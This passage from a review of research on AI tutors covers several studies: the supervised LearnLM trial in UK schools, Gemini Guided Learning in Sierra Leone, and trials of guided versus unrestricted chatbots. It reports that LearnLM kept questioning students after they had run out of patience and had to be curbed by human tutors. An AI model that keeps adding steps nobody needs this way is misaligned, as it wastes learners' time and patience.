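Only the ten studies in the last two rows measured what people learned. Adak and colleagues warn against treating the other 78 as failures, because a paper about a benchmark or a simulated student may never have claimed that anyone learned. But the share is also low among the 62 studies whose tutor follows an explicit approach to teaching, of which ten (16%) tested human learning.

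### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, describes a classroom trial of LearnLM, which Google trained on expert preferences. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 used it at five UK secondary schools.

On Eedi, students work through short units of multiple-choice maths questions and get help if they answer a unit's first question wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to get this help as either a pre-written hint about the mistake or an online chat with a tutor. For students in the chat group, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM for each session.

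LearnLM drafted each message to a student, and one of 17 expert tutors approved, edited or replaced the draft before it was sent. LearnLM also had a good deal of help from its prompt, which contained the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no changes or with only one or two characters changed, usually an emoji. A later review of the tutors' edits found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

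| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Right on at least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The test in the first row resembles the one TutorRL uses as its reward, in which the student tries the tutored problem again. Human tutors beat hints by about 26 points on this test, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit, which builds on the previous one. A developer who looked only at the retry would greatly overestimate how much the tutoring helped.

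LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit is 5.5 points, or one or two more students in a class of thirty. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so LearnLM could be slightly worse. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that it is better. Its 10-point lead over hints is much more certain.

An expert approved every message in the LearnLM sessions, so the study compared human tutors with a model supervised by a person, not with a model alone. Many students probably also had both kinds of tutor, because the platform chose the tutor again for each session. If they used what they had learned from one in a later session with the other, the measured difference would be too small.

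The tutors edited 926 of LearnLM's drafts, and 44.3% of those edits adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the student. That is about 410 messages, or one in nine of all drafts. All five tutors interviewed said LearnLM would keep asking questions after a student had run out of patience, including about answers the student already had right. One tutor imitated a typical student's reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

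This fault would not show up with a simulated student that never tires, and in the trial a human tutor caught it each time. The trial therefore can't show how much students would learn from LearnLM without supervision. It also can't show whether the tutors were right to step in, because nobody knows what the students would have learned from the questions the tutors held back.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

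Google's next trial was ten times larger, and nobody checked the tutor's messages before students saw them. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on this trial of Gemini's question-based Guided Learning feature. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone.

The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms continued as usual, though their teachers received the same day of training. In a Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the goals, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up.

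Oxford MeasurEd, an outside organization, wrote and ran the tests. The Guided Learning classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488, because the researchers randomized classrooms rather than students, so the trial in effect compares 24 classrooms with 24 others.

Some students did not take the final test. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, lists 1,637 students at the end and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who took both tests. It records no link between dropping out and being in a Guided Learning classroom.

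Students who were already good at maths gained the most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting ability. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. Google suspects that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker students back.

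This is good evidence that the whole package of devices, work in pairs, a new lesson structure and a teacher who prepared the prompts worked. Google calls the teachers' part essential. Teachers may also explain why classrooms averaged about 15 hours of use when the researchers had asked for 12. By contrast, Adak and colleagues cite a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, didn't by itself lead to much real tutoring.

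Gemini behaved as intended, asking scaffolding questions in 76.4% of its messages and giving direct solutions in 2.1%. But no classroom used ordinary Gemini in the same kind of lesson, so the trial can't show whether the questions caused the results. Google also replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

### Assistants with and without guidance

Other trials have compared an assistant that withholds answers with one that doesn't. In the best known, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school through four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, a version of the same model that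 gave hints designed by teachers and withheld solutions.

The pupils then took an exam without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor group had done 127% better in practice but scored about the same on the exam as those who had practised without AI. The hints prevented the harm but produced no extra learning measurable on the exam.

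*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, from the Technical University of Munich, reports a similar result from a programming experiment. A hint-based tutor and unrestricted AI both raised students' scores on the exercises, but neither improved their understanding of the concepts or their ability to read code. The tutor did make students more motivated.

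Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 students study a new topic by browsing only, with an AI assistant, or with an AI assistant and guidance on using it. They found no overall effect of the assistant, with or without guidance, on an exam taken without AI. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from the assistant with guidance, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions, so the assistant may have replaced some useful work.

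Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn, whereas the results above suggest that unguided AI at best makes no difference to learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

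| Test without AI | Students who had no AI | Gain from access to AI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 56.3% correct | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| One week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 points | 0.21 |

The first test had five questions and the second had ten, so the gain on each was less than half a question. The second gain is uncertain because its interval just includes zero. On the first test, students with AI access broke the rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

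Contractor and Reyes think ChatGPT helped these students and harmed the Turkish pupils because its effect depends on whether students use it to explain things or to do the work. Most of their students used it for explanations. A week later, students who had used it only for explanations were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the group without AI, while those who had used it only to do the work were 0.24 behind. Their theory makes sense, but the students chose how to use the AI, and the second group contained only about six people.

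The setting probably mattered too. The undergraduates had a fixed amount of time and could win money for good test scores, so they had little reason to use AI to finish early. Students doing homework have more reason to. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. This wasn't an experiment, so the drop may partly have another cause, such as students losing interest in school around the time they started using AI. But the drop is large, and lower exam scores are what one would expect if the AI was doing the homework.

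On average, AI seems to help. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials that tested students without AI and found a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That average mixes ordinary chatbots with specialized tutors. Guided Learning's gain of 0.258 is close to the 0.28 from ordinary ChatGPT, but we can't tell from these results which teaches better because the tests were so different. It is much easier to raise a score on five questions about something students read half an hour ago than a score on two months of school maths.

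### Reinforcement learning that chose the problems

In one large trial, reinforcement learning improved what students could do alone, but it was used to choose their exercises, not to change the chatbot. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

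The algorithm describes a student with three numbers: how well they do at the start of a module, the best they could reach, and how fast they improve. These numbers are unknown, so the algorithm keeps many possible sets of values. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how good their conversation with the chatbot was. The algorithm then gives more weight to the sets that fit these estimates. Next, it simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one with the highest predicted performance, and gives the student the first problem in that sequence. After that problem, it repeats the process, starting from the updated weights.

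This is also a kind of simulated student, and a much cruder one than the Llama model used to train TutorRL and EDUARDO. But the researchers calibrated it on real students in an earlier pilot, and it only has to predict which difficulty level will help.

The students took a written exam without digital devices at the end of the course. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). Students with adaptive problems completed about as many problems as the others, but spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains the gain, but acknowledge that they didn't randomize engagement, so something else may have caused both.

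Because the chatbot was the same in both groups, the choice of problems must have caused the difference. EDUARDO's training discouraged setting work for the student to do alone. At least for beginners, it may be better to optimize the choice of the next exercise than what the tutor says next.

### Why liking and learning can part

Exams like these are slow and expensive. It is faster and cheaper to ask students whether a tutor helped them, and chatbot companies already collect huge numbers of such ratings. But people are often poor judges of how much they have just learned.

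Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching in physics classes at Harvard. Some students heard a polished lecture, while others first worked on the problems themselves and then saw the same solutions. Both sessions used identical content and materials, according to The Teaching Professor. The students who had worked on the problems learned more but felt that they had learned less.

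The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* lists some of the statements the students rated. Those at the lecture agreed more strongly that they had learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses were like this. The researchers repeated the experiment a semester later and got the same result.

One explanation is that when an expert explains something smoothly, students mistake following the explanation for being able to do it themselves. Another, which Deslauriers gave in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), is that students can take the effort of active learning as a sign that they are learning badly. The algebra student who reads that 3x + 12 = 21 will probably just agree, while the one who works out 15 and 7 finds out that she was wrong and may well give her tutor the lower rating.

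Students feel they learn less from active teaching in some studies but not in others. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because years of study had made them better at judging their own learning.

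Students' impressions of AI are unreliable in a less predictable way. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to ChatGPT raised test scores and made the task more enjoyable, but students with access rated their own knowledge no higher than students without it rated theirs. Students without access thought AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual gain of 3.9. Students with access came close, guessing 3.0 points.

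In the British trial, students did more than 25 points better on the retry after tutoring than after hints. Yet they rated tutoring only slightly more helpful, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for hints, and with only 27 replies that gap could easily be chance.

So a high rating is weak evidence of learning, and a low rating isn't evidence that a tutor is making students think and learn. Demanding effort from students helps only as long as they keep working. The Harvard students were in a classroom and had to finish the problems, but a student alone with a chatbot can close the window. One of the tutors who supervised LearnLM said that frustrated students often lost all interest in the question.

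### Has anyone tested the training itself?

To find out whether pedagogical training helps people learn, a trial would have to give students the same tutor with and without that training. The trials above made other comparisons:

| Trial | What students used | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM in the UK | LearnLM with a supervising tutor | Human tutors, written hints |
| Sierra Leone | Lessons with Guided Learning | Ordinary lessons |
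| Turkey | GPT-4 with teachers' hints | GPT-4 without them, no AI |
| Franco and colleagues | AI with guidance for the student | AI without guidance, browsing |
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT and ordinary resources | Ordinary resources only |
| Chung and colleagues | A chatbot with adaptive problems | The same chatbot with fixed problems |

Some of these trials kept the chatbot the same and changed the instructions or the exercises, but none changed only how the chatbot was trained. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published trial that compares what people learn from the same tutor with and without pedagogical reinforcement learning. Macina and colleagues compared EDUARDO with the model it started from, but only on simulated students and benchmarks.

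The closest evidence from real learners comes from *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of English conversation practice. It trained a small Qwen model to imitate teachers in real online lessons, then used GRPO to reward it for choosing a suitable teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or flagging an error. Fifty learners talked to several tutors without knowing which was which. They gave the trained tutor the highest average rating, 5.54 out of 7, and rated it above the original model on all four aspects of teaching.

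The ratings are encouraging, but nobody tested the learners' English afterwards, and the Harvard experiment is a good reason not to assume that test scores would match them. The model was also trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the original can't separate their effects.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026) concludes instead that optimizing a measure of good teaching can make a tutor worse. It compared fine-tuned versions of a model with the original, and it used both automatic measures and expert ratings. However, no educator rated the original model, so the expert ratings can't show what fine-tuning changed. The paper also didn't test learners.

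Indirect evidence comes from experiments that change how an assistant behaves, or how students use it, without retraining it. If students learn more when an assistant behaves better, training it to behave better should also help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI tool more actively. In four of them, these learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests.

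But three of the six steered the student, through written advice or a requirement to take notes. In a fourth, which had the largest gain, learners followed a structured sequence of prompts, so it isn't clear whether the tutor or the student was doing better. Only two clearly changed how the tutor behaved. One is the Turkish trial, where the gain of 0.18 is measured against GPT Base, which had left pupils worse off than no AI. The other, which appears to be the Munich programming experiment, found no difference in learning between the hint-based tutor and ChatGPT.
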